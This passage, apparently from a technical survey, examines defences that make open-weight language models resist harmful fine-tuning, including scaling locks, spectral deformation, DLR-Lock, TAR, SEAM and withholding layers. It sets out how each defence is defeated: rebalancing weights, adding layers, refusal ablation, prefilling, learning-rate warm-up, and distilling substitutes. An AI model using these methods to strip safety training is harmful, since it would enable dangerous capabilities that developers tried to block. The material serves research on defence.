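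Drawing random weights from a fixed range can also limit which functions a network can approximate. Expressivity results of this kind usually let the attacker select useful units. *How Powerful are Shallow Neural Networks with Bandlimited Random Weights?* (2020) instead studies networks that can only recombine fixed random units, with weights drawn from a bounded range. For broad classes of functions, some error remains even with infinitely many units.

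### Editing both ends

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) tested an arrangement close to W₂W₁W₀, with a fixed middle and two editable ends. They gave a two-layer transformer random weights and trained only the embeddings and the output layer, which turns vectors back into tokens.

| Task | Both ends trained, width 1,024 | Both ends trained, width 16 | Output layer only, width 1,024 |
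|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Finding a labelled value in a list | 100% | 7.5% | 17.7% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 27.3% |
| Checking that brackets balance | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% |

Training steered the inputs into a small subspace in which the random layers happened to do the right calculation. A wide middle contains many more such subspaces than a narrow one. An attacker who could edit only the output end failed at the first three tasks, because the inputs had already gone through the random layers without being steered into such a subspace.

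The same method was poor at storing facts. When trained to memorise arbitrary associations between numbers, the random transformer stored 0.41 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 2.88 for a fully trained one. When trained on children's stories, it learned to write grammatical sentences that made little sense. Even if the protected weights contribute nothing, an attacker may therefore still be able to add a simple procedure, but not much knowledge.

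### Why a solution can exist and still be expensive

The theorems guarantee that suitable values exist for the editable weights, but not that training will find them quickly. In the two-matrix example, if W₁ = diag(2, 0.001), nothing is erased, and W₂ = [[0, 1000], [0.5, 0]] performs the swap. But each step of plain gradient descent reduces the error for each number by a fraction proportional to the square of the factor by which W₁ scales it. That square is 4 for the first number and 0.000001 for the second, so the second takes about four million times as many steps to learn. An attacker who can read W₁ can calculate W₂ directly instead of training it, but a customer of a fine-tuning service can't read W₁.

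A real adapter ran into a limit of this sort. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained LoRA adapters on random token sequences, which a model can predict only by storing them. On a small pre-trained model, one adapter stored 2.80 bits per parameter. On a random model with the same architecture, it stored 0.71. That looks like evidence that adapters need the knowledge in the frozen weights, but the real obstacle was the scale of the output. The random model's highest possible score for a token was about 3.8, with the scores of the other 2,047 near zero. The most probability it could give to any token was therefore

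e^3.8 ÷ (e^3.8 + 2,047) ≈ 2%

which saves only about half of the 11 bits needed to specify a token. When Tan and colleagues added a single trainable number that multiplied all the scores, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, more than on the pre-trained model with the same addition. They cite a related finding by Hazan and colleagues that LoRA on random networks recovers most of the accuracy of full training. A developer who had measured only the 0.71 would have credited the frozen weights with a protection that one editable number removes.

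Prompts involve no weight edits, so they show most clearly the difference between whether a user can make up for the protected weights and how much effort that takes. A soft prompt is a list of vectors that the user places before the request. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that a soft prompt can make a single random attention layer approximate any function that doesn't change too abruptly. The prompt in effect stores example inputs with their answers, and attention averages the answers of the examples nearest to the request. The weights have to satisfy a rank condition so that certain linear equations have a solution, and random Gaussian weights almost always satisfy it.

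The price is the length of the prompt. For n prompt vectors, a function of smoothness α, and inputs that vary in d independent ways, the error shrinks roughly as

n^(−2α / (2α + d))

With α = 1, halving the error takes four times as many vectors when d = 2 and 2,048 times as many when d = 20. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, 190 trained prompt vectors stored 0.19 bits per parameter, a sixteenth of what a LoRA adapter of the same size stored.

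Training sometimes does better than a theorem suggests. Zeng and Lee found that, with adapters of very low rank, gradient training on multi-layer networks gave a smaller error than the adapters they constructed for their proof. Giannou and colleagues, however, say explicitly that their results may not carry over to gradient training. The sizes in these theorems are therefore unreliable estimates of what a real attack needs, and may be too large or too small.

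### What a real bound would require

Suppose every weight outside the protected part P is editable. The output then has the form

output = E₂(P(E₁(x)), S(x))

E₁ and E₂ are the editable layers before and after P, and S(x) is the information that reaches E₂ without going through P. If S(x) contains what the attack needs, the attacker can train E₂ to ignore P. The developer therefore first has to make sure that the information the attack needs can reach E₂ only through P.

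That still isn't enough if P passes on all the information it receives, since the attacker can then edit the later layers to process it however they want. Either P has to discard some distinction that the attack depends on, or the attack has to depend on knowledge that P doesn't supply. Building a good enough substitute for P also has to be hard, because an attacker with the model file can delete P and insert their own module.

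Removing refusals rarely meets these requirements. To answer a harmful chemistry question, the later layers need information about the question. A model that is useful to chemists already has to pass on almost the same information for harmless questions, so the attack needs nothing extra from P.

Adding a capability is different, because the attacker may have to supply knowledge that the whole model lacks. Reinforcement learning is a poor way to supply it. When Tan and colleagues hid random two-digit codes in a training set, supervised training stored 92% of the information in them. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model hardly ever guessed a code correctly and so was rarely rewarded. The tiny reinforcement-learning updates described earlier succeeded on maths that the model could largely do already. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters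 than Llama models at every size, and suggest that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems.

Storage capacity only mildly limits an attacker who has the right data. Tan and colleagues calculate that a rank-16 adapter on a model of 7 billion parameters could hold about 10 megabytes of incompressible data. Locking the MLPs would reduce this, because attention adapters stored about two-thirds as much per parameter as MLP adapters in their small model, and less than a quarter as much in Qwen2.5-0.5B. In the small model, the attacker could make up the difference with a larger adapter.

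### The cost to honest users

When a bottleneck discards information, honest users lose it as well as attackers. In the two-matrix network with only W₂ editable, suppose that honest users need the maps T₁, T₂, … and the attacker needs A. W₁ can erase only directions that all the honest maps ignore, but it must erase at least one that A uses. It can therefore stop the attacker without harming honest users only if A depends on a direction that no honest task uses. For example, if honest tasks use the first two of three numbers and the attack uses the third, setting W₁ = diag(1, 1, 0) stops the attack and leaves the honest tasks unaffected.

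If the attacker can also edit a layer before W₁, this protection disappears, because they can send the third number through the first channel. To stop them, the rank of W₁ must be lower than the rank of A, but to serve honest users it must be at least as high as the rank of every Tᵢ. Both conditions can hold only if the attack is more complex than anything an honest user wants to do. Harmful answers are generally no more complex than harmless ones, so a bottleneck narrow enough to block them would probably ruin the model.

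An exact barrier therefore seems realistic only when the harmful task depends on something separate, such as a body of knowledge that ordinary users don't need. Otherwise, a developer can only increase the effort the attack requires.

### Measuring the expense

Sakamoto and colleagues define the cost of an attack so that it doesn't depend on any one method. Let g be the released model and p the performance that the attacker wants on some task. The adaptation cost is

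C(g → p) = the lowest cost of any feasible attack that reaches p

Here "feasible" describes a procedure the attacker could actually carry out. If it takes 20 failed runs to find a learning rate that works, all 20 count toward the resources the attack requires.

They then compare g with the original model f. A defence has *locking factor* κ if

C(g → p) ≥ κ × C(f → p)

for every task and every level of performance, with both costs in GPU-hours. The defence also has to preserve the model's usefulness, so its loss on any task may rise by no more than a small tolerance ε.

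Suppose that adapting the original model takes 10 GPU-hours. On the protected model, full fine-tuning takes 90 and LoRA takes 60, so κ appears to be 6. If someone then finds an attack that takes 20, κ was never more than 2. Because κ is defined by the attack that needs the least compute, experiments can only set an upper limit on it. The definition also covers every task, so κ falls to about 1 if the defence fails to make even one task harder. These tasks include harmless ones, so honest users also need more compute to adapt the model.

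An attack can be inexpensive even when κ is large. At κ = 100, the refusal ablation that Arditi and colleagues priced at under $5 would cost less than $500. GPU-hours also don't include the cost of collecting data, which may be the larger obstacle for an attacker who wants to add a dangerous capability.

### The ceiling, and who pays it

An attacker always has the option of replacing the model by pre-training or distilling an equivalent one. Let R be the cost of the cheapest replacement that can be adapted as easily as f. Since the attacker can pay R and then adapt the replacement,

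C(g → p) ≤ R + C(f → p)

and dividing by C(f → p) gives

κ ≤ 1 + R ÷ C(f → p)

If a replacement takes 10,000 GPU-hours and the adaptation takes 10, κ can't exceed 1,001. If the adaptation also takes 10,000 GPU-hours, κ can't exceed 2. This is why Sakamoto and colleagues consider only attackers whose budget is far below R. The ceiling also falls if another developer has already released a comparable model without a lock, because R is then only the effort of downloading it, and the protection is worth almost nothing.

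An attacker may be able to undo the protection without replacing the whole model, for instance by training an ordinary module to imitate each protected one. For the lock that Sakamoto and colleagues designed, this took about as much compute as applying the lock. The attacker does it only once, so it makes most sense for someone with many tasks. Suppose that undoing a lock takes 10,000 GPU-hours and that the lock raises the compute needed to adapt the model to each task from 10 GPU-hours to 60. An attacker with one task would use less compute by leaving the lock in place. Undoing it saves 50 GPU-hours per task, so it reduces total compute only for an attacker with more than 200 tasks.

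Those 200 tasks can belong to different people. Attackers can pool their resources, or one of them can undo the lock and publish the result. After that, everyone else needs 10 GPU-hours, the same as if the developer had never locked the model. A developer who releases weights publicly therefore has to plan for the most capable attacker willing to share, even if almost no one who downloads the model could undo the lock alone.

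## Making released modules hard to retrain

A developer can't stop people from editing a published module, but can publish it in a form that gives the same outputs and is much harder to train. The simplest method takes seconds to apply, and an attacker can reverse it just as quickly.

### Scaling one layer up and the next one down

Suppose a network with two weights computes y = w₂ × ReLU(w₁x). With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, the input x = 1 gives y = 6. If the developer divides w₁ by 100 and multiplies w₂ by 100, the weights become 0.02 and 300, and the output is still 300 × 0.02 = 6. The output is also unchanged for every other input, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

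Training becomes much more sensitive to step size. Adding 0.01 to the first weight used to move the output from 6 to 6.03, and now moves it to 9. The gradient for that weight is also 100 times larger, so at the same learning rate, gradient descent takes a step 100 times bigger on a weight that affects the output 100 times more. The attacker has to cut the learning rate by a factor of about 7,000 to keep training stable. The second weight then hardly moves, because its gradient is now 100 times smaller.

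The attacker can undo this without knowing the factor of 100. The file contains a weight of 0.02 next to a weight of 300, and setting both to √(0.02 × 300) ≈ 2.45 balances the network without changing its output. Sakamoto and colleagues point out that in a real model, the attacker can compare the overall sizes of neighbouring matrices and rebalance them.

A second version works wherever two matrices follow each other with nothing in between, like the value and output matrices in attention. The developer picks an invertible matrix A and publishes AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹ in place of W₁ and W₂. Suppose W₁ is the identity matrix, W₂ = diag(2, 3) and A = [[100, 99], [99, 98]]. The published matrices are

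AW₁ = [[100, 99], [99, 98]]

W₂A⁻¹ = [[−196, 198], [297, −300]]

The product of the two new matrices is still diag(2, 3). But adding 0.01 to the top-left entry of the first new matrix changes the first column of the product from (2, 0) to (0.04, 2.97). The same change to the original W₁ would have changed that column only to (2.02, 0).

To remove this lock, the attacker multiplies the two published matrices to get diag(2, 3), then splits it into two equal factors, each diag(√2, √3). The attacker can do the same for matrices of any size with singular value decomposition, and the result doesn't depend on which A the developer chose.

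Some attackers wouldn't need to undo the lock. Sakamoto and colleagues applied a scaling factor of 100 to a small matrix problem. Plain gradient descent diverged at two of three learning rates and stalled at the third. Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, converged at all three, though more slowly than without the scaling. Most people fine-tune language models with Adam or a close variant.

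The developer could instead use training to search for weights that are hard to retrain, hoping they have no simple pattern an attacker could spot. Sakamoto and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They rewarded weights that were far from the originals, or that made the loss change sharply in response to small edits. No run matched simple scaling without also changing what the network computes. The developer has to find these weights by gradient descent, the same method they are meant to block, and the attacker has access to the same gradients.

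### Stretching a few directions

Spectral deformation applies the scaling trick to the directions that a matrix stretches most. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches different directions. The developer picks a few matrices, multiplies their largest singular values by a large number α, and inserts an extra layer after each matrix to shrink the same directions by α. For example, if a matrix stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1, and α is 10,000, the published matrix stretches them by 30,000 and 1. The extra layer multiplies the first direction by 0.0001, which brings the overall stretch back to 3.

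*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) explains why this slows training. Gradient descent is stable only at learning rates up to roughly 1/L, where L is the maximum curvature of the loss. The paper proves a lower bound on L that grows with the largest singular values of the weight matrices, so a larger α forces a smaller learning rate. Many language models stop learning at rates below about 10⁻⁶, because the updates become too small to have a numerical effect. A large enough α therefore leaves the attacker with no learning rate that works.

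To test this, Rosati and colleagues took a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose biosecurity knowledge had been suppressed by earlier training, and tried to teach it back. They counted an attack as successful once the model scored over 60% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. Without the lock, attacks succeeded in 26 to 120 training steps, depending on the learning rate. They then locked five randomly chosen layers by multiplying the 25 largest singular values in each by 10,000. Every retraining run then diverged, across five learning rates and three random seeds. The lock itself changed scores on general benchmarks by at most one point.

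Blocking the removal of refusals took a stronger lock. With α = 10,000, some fine-tuning runs on harmful answers still succeeded, and only α = 1,000,000 made every run diverge. A weak lock helped the attacker. With α = 1,000 and the lowest learning rate, harmful fine-tuning ended after an average of 33 steps instead of 293, with a slightly higher harmfulness score. Optimisers like Adam can benefit from the larger gradients as long as training doesn't diverge.

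An attacker who notices the extra layers can multiply each one back into the matrix before it. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and don't try to hide the layers, because they prove a more general attack would work anyway. That attack splits a matrix that stretches a direction by 1,000,000 into three matrices that each stretch it by 100. With k matrices, each stretches it by only the k-th root of the original factor.

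This gives the attacker a large advantage. In a test with one locked layer in Llama-3.1-8B, two added layers were enough to restore training at α = 1,000,000, and three were enough at α = 1,000,000,000. The attacker therefore needed only one more layer to overcome a lock a thousand times stronger. Locking every layer worked better, because moderate stretching in many layers adds up. On a model with 360 million parameters, the attack needed about four times as many parameters at α = 100,000 and ten times as many at α = 10,000,000. Even then, the time per training step rose only from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

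Rosati and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions about inputs and activation functions, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. Any lock that slows gradient descent in this way is therefore vulnerable to the same attack. They recommend such locks for preventing accidents, such as a user unintentionally fine-tuning away a model's refusals, but not for stopping a determined attacker. Even in that role, the locks have the drawback of blocking harmless fine-tuning as well.

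### Replacing every MLP

DLR-Lock, which Sakamoto and colleagues designed, relies on a difference between running a network and training it. Running a network takes only a forward pass, and the computer can discard each layer's output once the next layer has used it. Training adds a backward pass, which needs those outputs again to calculate the gradients, so the computer has to either store them or recalculate them. A module with a very large number of intermediate outputs can therefore take much more memory or computation to train than to run.

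DLR-Lock replaces every MLP in the model with a long chain of thin layers and leaves the attention modules as they were. Each thin layer computes

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + αᵢUᵢσ(VᵢNorm(hᵢ))

Vᵢ compresses the token's vector to r numbers, σ is an activation function, Uᵢ expands the result back to full size, and αᵢ is a trainable scale. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba, the token vector has 1,024 numbers and r is 32. Each thin layer therefore has 2 × 1,024 × 32 = 65,536 weights, plus about a thousand for the rescaling step. An original MLP has about 9.4 million weights, enough for 141 thin layers. The model has 28 MLPs, so the locked version has 3,948 thin layers.

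The developer trains the chains by distillation in two stages, first training each chain separately to reproduce the outputs of the MLP it replaces. Small errors build up across the 28 chains, so the developer then trains them all together until the whole model's predictions match the original's.

The locked copy loses some ability, and larger models lose more. MMLU scores fell from 40.3% to 36.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, from 55.4% to 48.5% for Qwen3-1.7B, and from 73.0% to 58.1% for Qwen3-8B. On this test, locking the 8B model removes most of its advantage over the unlocked 1.7B model.

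Sakamoto and colleagues give two reasons for the loss at 8B. They used the same amount of distillation data at every size, and they didn't have the data Alibaba used to train Qwen. They removed the second problem by pre-training their own models and locking them with the same data. But those models scored no better than guessing on MMLU even before locking, so their results can't show whether the loss would disappear.

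The lock also slows the model for honest users. With custom code for the chains, the locked 8B model took 1.22 times as long as the original to process input text in sequences of 32,768 tokens, and 2.35 times as long in sequences of 1,024.

### How much harder the locked model is to train

The main test was fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table gives the lowest loss each method reached across the learning rates tried.

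| Model | What the attacker trains | Best loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | All weights | 2.337 |
| Locked | All weights | 2.499 |
| Locked | LoRA adapters on attention only | 2.638 |

The locked model never reached the unlocked model's best loss. To reach a loss of 2.499, it needed 4.8 times as many training tokens as the unlocked model. It also had to calculate its intermediate outputs twice to fit in memory, which raised the arithmetic from 6 to 8 operations per weight for every token. The locked model therefore needed 4.8 × 8/6 = 6.4 times as much computation to reach that loss. At 1.7 billion parameters, the same calculation gives 13.3 times as much.

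Sakamoto and colleagues call 6.4 a floor because faster code can't reduce the number of operations. But it is a floor only for their fine-tuning method, and a better method could need fewer operations.

Measured time was 109 times longer, partly because the code was unoptimised. In a test of a single chain, standard compilation cut the extra time needed for training, compared with running, to between 9% and 40% of its original length. The developer's custom code for running the chain cut forward-pass time by more, to between 2% and 18% of its original length, so training remained unusually slow compared with running the model.

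In the last row of the table, the attacker leaves the protected MLPs alone and trains the ordinary attention modules. The attacker appears to do poorly, but Sakamoto and colleagues compare the result with training all the weights of the unlocked model. Even on the unlocked model, small attention adapters would probably have done worse than full training, since Schulman found that attention adapters did worse than MLP adapters on ordinary Llama and Qwen models. The lock may therefore not explain all of the gap between 2.337 and 2.638.

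Freezing the chains doesn't avoid their memory use either. The backward pass still goes through them to reach the attention modules below, and the rescaling step in each thin layer needs its original input, which must be stored or recalculated. Without recalculation, the frozen chains alone needed about 70 GB in this test, and the run didn't fit on an 80 GB processor.

Sakamoto and colleagues tested more tasks on the models they pre-trained themselves. The ratios below compare the locked model with the unlocked one at 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

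| Task | Training needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 2.5×, 3.1×, 2.4× | 62×, 48×, 40× |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.2×, 2.2×, 1.5× | 47×, 27×, 17× |
| BeaverTails (harmful answers) | 3.2×, 2.2×, 1.9× | 39×, 17×, 17× |
| SST-2 (positive or negative sentences) | 1.0×, 1.0×, 0.9× | 29×, 21×, 15× |

For Alpaca and BeaverTails, the first ratio compares the training needed to reach the locked model's best loss, and the second compares the time each model took to reach its own best loss.

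On SST-2, the lock made each step slower but added almost no steps. The 8B model reached 90% accuracy after 164 steps when locked and 174 when unlocked. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that a pre-trained model already separates positive sentences from negative ones, so fine-tuning has to change little beyond the model's final output. Removing refusals may be a similar task, because safety-trained models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after an attack, and only their responses change.

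The locked models' best loss was 0.046 to 0.053 higher than the unlocked models' on BeaverTails, a dataset of questions with answers that most of its annotators judged unsafe. This loss measures how well a model predicts those answers, and Sakamoto and colleagues say that it doesn't directly measure harmfulness. The models also had no safety training, so they had no refusals to remove.

Refusal ablation doesn't need a backward pass. An attacker would make the same edit as on an ordinary model, but would also apply it to the Uᵢ matrices, because they write to the residual stream. Repeating the edit for 3,948 thin matrices would take little compute. The experiments on DLR-Lock measure how hard retraining is, so they don't show whether it would withstand this attack, but nothing in DLR-Lock's design seems likely to prevent it.

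Sakamoto and colleagues locked their own 1.7B model with chains of different depths, from 142 thin layers to a single wide one. After fine-tuning on WikiText, all the locked versions ended at about the same loss, which was higher than the unlocked model's. Depth makes each training step slower and uses more memory, but it doesn't explain why the locked model learns less. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute the higher loss to the mismatch between the new architecture and the original MLPs. Another possibility is that any distilled copy is harder to fine-tune. The replacement modules were trained on only 0.82 billion tokens in the second stage, whereas the original model was pre-trained on 140 billion.

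### Turning the chains back into MLPs

An attacker can also reverse the distillation by copying the attention modules from the locked model, training 28 new MLPs to imitate the chains, and fine-tuning the result like any other model. The locked model only has to run forward to supply examples, so the attacker never has to backpropagate through the chains.

For Qwen3-0.6B, the recovery run that reached the best range of results with the least compute used 7.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, compared with 6.3 × 10¹⁸ for applying the lock. Recovery therefore took about 50 times as much compute as one fine-tuning run on the unlocked model. If each task takes 6.4 times as much compute to fine-tune on the locked model, ten tasks would take the equivalent of 64 runs with the lock in place, or 60 if the lock is reversed first (50 for recovery and 10 for fine-tuning). Reversing the lock would thus save compute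 from the tenth task onwards. The recovered model was still improving when the experiment ended, so a perfect recovery would take more compute.

Sakamoto and colleagues argue that the developer has another advantage because only it has the data used to train and lock the model. This advantage was small in their tests. With four times as much computation as the run that used the least, an attacker reached a perplexity of 15.20 with the developer's data and 15.70 with public web text (lower is better).

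They didn't test an attack that recovers only some of the layers. They expect it to need an amount of compute between that of fine-tuning the locked model directly and that of recovering all the layers, because every layer left locked still slows the backward pass. But the backward pass can stop at the lowest layer the attacker trains, so locked layers below that one don't slow it. An attacker could restore the MLPs in the top eight layers, train only those layers, and use the 20 locked layers below them only in the forward pass. Lee and colleagues removed refusals from one model by training only its last eight layers, so this attack might work with a fraction of the compute of 50 fine-tuning runs.

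### Training the whole model to resist

Another kind of hardening leaves the architecture unchanged and trains all the weights to resist harmful fine-tuning specifically. Unlike spectral deformation and DLR-Lock, it is meant to keep the model easy for honest users to adapt.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduces TAR, which first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, for example by suppressing its knowledge of a dangerous subject. TAR then simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the released weights so that the model remains safe after each attack. Calculating the exact adjustment would mean tracing gradients back through every step of the simulated attack. TAR avoids this by writing the attacked weights as

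attack(θ) = θ + attack′(θ)

where attack′(θ) is the change that the attack makes, and using a simple approximation for the gradient through that change.

SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on ordinary ones. An attacker's step of size η changes the loss on ordinary examples by about

−η(g_a · g_b)

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, train the model until the gradients of its loss on harmful answers (g_a) and on ordinary examples (g_b) point in roughly opposite directions. Learning to give harmful answers then makes the model worse at everything else. If g_a = (2, 0), g_b = (−1, 0) and η = 0.1, one step of an attack raises the loss on ordinary examples by 0.2. They also raise the initial loss on harmful answers, so that an attack needs more steps and does more damage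 to the model. In their tests, weak attacks left the model mostly harmless and strong ones made it useless.

### Small changes to the attack

TAR's training covers only a sample of the ways to fine-tune a model. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested a version of Llama-3-8B that had been trained with TAR to forget hazardous biology. In TAR's own evaluation, three of the fine-tuning attacks had left the model's WMDP-Bio score either near the 25% expected from guessing or at about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with the original code and different random seeds. In the best run of each attack, the model scored over 60%, close to its score before TAR.

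Qi and colleagues also found why some attack runs failed. The first few training steps on a TAR model produce enormous gradients, which seem to cause updates large enough to damage the model. An attacker can avoid this by starting with very small updates. When Qi and colleagues lengthened this warm-up from 30 steps to 100 and gradually lowered the learning rate afterwards, the attack worked consistently. TAR's protection, much like that of spectral deformation, therefore seems to depend partly on unstable training, which a standard training technique removes.

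Rosati and colleagues measured how much delay remains. A TAR model scored only 31% on WMDP-Bio after 510 steps at the lowest learning rate they tried, but it passed 60% after about 66 steps at the highest. It took 20 steps with a model whose developer had suppressed the same knowledge using a method called ELM, without training it to resist tampering. TAR therefore made the attacker take about three times as many steps, a real but small increase in work.

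Averaging results across attacks can hide such failures. TAR's evaluation averaged over 28 attacks, only two of which used LoRA, and LoRA largely broke the defence. An attacker would use LoRA, so the worst result matters much more than the average.

Qi and colleagues also doubt that these methods remove knowledge. When they fine-tuned the TAR model only on text from the set that TAR was meant to preserve, its WMDP-Bio score largely recovered. An earlier TAR model's score rose from near chance to over 45% without any training, when they changed the prompt format and used a fairer way of reading its answers. They found the same problem in RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal representation of harmful text towards random noise. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the harmful answers.

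One recommendation is that developers state exactly which attacks a defence can withstand, as manufacturers do for safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim for DLR-Lock would name the task, the attack and the increase in computation, such as 6.4 times for fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen3-0.6B on Wikipedia text.

### Attacks without any training

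TAR and SEAM both prepare a model for gradient-based attacks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* tests them against refusal ablation and prefilling, which don't use gradients. It reports that these attacks raised attack success rates (ASR) from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The results differ greatly between the two defences. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without an attack and after ablation.

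| Test | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection against ablation on AdvBench and HarmBench. It is designed to counter training steps along the harmful gradient, and ablation involves no such steps. In these tests, SEAM was also trained on different data than Wang and colleagues used, which may have weakened it. TAR did better, though its ASR on HarmBench was already 29% without an attack, an exception to the "below 10%" figure. The lowest figure in the reported range, 16%, comes from TAR on a one-billion-parameter model.

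Prefilling the answer with "Sure, here are some ideas" was much weaker on the 8B model, where it raised ASR by at most nine or ten percentage points on either defended model. It worked better on smaller models, and combining it with ablation raised SEAM's ASR on a 3B model from 41% to 80%.

TAR's better results came with a large loss of ability. The 8B model's MMLU score was 68.0% with no added defence, 63.0% with SEAM and 47.4% with TAR. Guessing would score 25%, so TAR removed almost half of the model's advantage over chance. Some of TAR's lower ASR may reflect a less capable model, since the judge counted an attack as successful only if the answer was actually harmful.

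As with the undefended model, a request counts as answered in these figures if any of 96 edits succeeded. A single edit chosen at random raised SEAM's ASR to only 4% or 5%. But when the attacker first tried the edits on a separate set of requests and kept the best ten, SEAM's ASR was between 70% and 96%, nearly as high as with all 96 edits. The figures for TAR are less reliable. The full search against TAR gives 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench in the test of smaller budgets, but 62% and 33% in the main results.

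The paper also proposes a partial fix, *abliteration-resistant tuning* (ART). At each training step, ART calculates a refusal direction for every layer and finds the layer where removing that direction makes harmful answers most likely. It then adjusts the original weights to make harmful answers less likely after that removal. On Gemma3-1B, a small Google model, ART lowered the ASR of ablation from 93% to 49% on its own, from 80% to 64% when added to SEAM, and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR. With ART alone, the model also refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

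On Llama-3.1-8B, ART lowered the ASR of ablation on BeaverTails from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning, which still succeeded 77% of the time. TAR alone had an ASR of 83% under ablation here, compared with 26% in the first set of experiments, so its resistance seems to depend heavily on how it is trained and tested. Adding ART to TAR gave the best balance, with an ASR of 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for ablation. An attacker who has the file can try both attacks and would choose ablation, which succeeds more often and takes fewer resources.

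## Withholding some layers and releasing the rest

An attacker has a copy of any hardened module in the release, but not of the layers the developer withholds. The attacker has to run those layers wherever the developer makes them available, or build replacements.

### Training a substitute

Suppose a developer releases 30 of a model's 32 layers and runs the other two on a server or in a sealed device. To copy the model, an attacker adds two new layers of the right shape to the public 30, sends prompts to the complete model, and records its outputs. The attacker then trains the new layers until the copy gives the same outputs, which is distillation with most of the student model already trained.

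How much an attacker learns from each query depends on what they can see. Text reveals one token at a time, which is at most 15 bits if the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Logits, the model's scores for every possible next token, give 32,000 numbers at each step. Hidden states are the vectors that pass between layers. An attacker who sees the ones that enter and leave the missing layers can train the substitute without running the rest of the model. If a model runs on a customer's machine with its bottom layers hidden, the developer can't easily keep the output of those layers secret, because the public layers need it as input.

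With logits, the attacker can sometimes calculate a secret matrix instead of training a substitute. A transformer's last step multiplies the final vector h by an output matrix W:

logits = Wh

If the vocabulary has three tokens, h is a single number, and W is the column (2, 1, −1), then every set of logits is a multiple of that column, such as (4, 2, −2) or (−6, −3, 3). A few queries are enough to learn that h is a single number and that W is some multiple of (2, 1, −1). In a real model, the number of independent directions among the logits shows how many numbers h has, and those directions determine W up to an unknown invertible matrix.

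In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the whole output matrix of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20, using the ordinary API and no access to the models' weights. They estimated that recovering GPT-3.5-turbo's matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries. If a partial release makes everything below the output matrix public, the attacker also knows the matrix's input for every query and can solve for the matrix exactly. The output matrix is therefore a poor choice of layer to withhold if the attacker can see logits.

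### Hiding the bottom layers

In *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for a better choice. They considered customers such as hospitals, which can't send private data to an outside service but want to adapt a model to their own work. The vendor would install the model on the customer's machines with a few layers sealed in secure hardware.

They assume that the attacker knows the architecture of the sealed layers and can see both the model's final output and the vectors that leave the sealed part. The attacker puts randomly initialised layers in the gap and tries three kinds of training: adjusting the whole copy to match the final output, adjusting only the substitute to match the final output, or training the substitute alone to match the hidden states. The measure of success is the *distillation ratio*:

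R = average score of the copy ÷ average score of the original

Huang and colleagues hid two of the 80 layers in Llama2-70B and trained the whole copy on about 51,000 examples. The table shows the results.

| Test | Original | Copy, bottom two hidden | Copy, top two hidden | Copy, all layers hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (guessing scores 50%) | 80.7% | 50.5% | 79.1% | 50.8% |
| MMLU (guessing scores 25%) | 63.1% | 23.2% | 63.6% | 23.0% |
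| TriviaQA | 73.5% | 0.0% | 52.7% | 0.0% |
| GSM8K | 53.2% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 0.0% |
| Average distillation ratio, 16 tests | | 22% | 75% | 23% |

A ratio of 22% is what a model gets by guessing on the multiple-choice tests and failing all the others, so hiding the bottom two layers stopped this attack completely. Hiding the top two left the attacker with a copy that matched the original on MMLU and did about half as well on school maths.

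The other two kinds of training gave the same result. More data barely helped the attacker either when the vendor hid the first layer. On Llama2-7B, increasing the attacker's data from 51,000 to 500,000 examples raised the ratio only from 25.3% to 25.8%. When the vendor hid only the last layer, the same increase raised the ratio from 86.5% to 96.9%.

Hiding two layers did little to reduce what customers gained from fine-tuning. With the bottom two layers hidden, fine-tuning raised Llama2-70B's maths score from 53.2% to 62.4%, its coding score from 24.9% to 44.0% and its score on a finance test from 37.5 to 87.5. Hiding the top two layers instead gave nearly the same scores. Hiding more layers does make fine-tuning less effective. When Huang and colleagues increased the number of hidden layers in Llama2-7B from one to five, its maths accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 29% to 21%.

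### The argument for early layers

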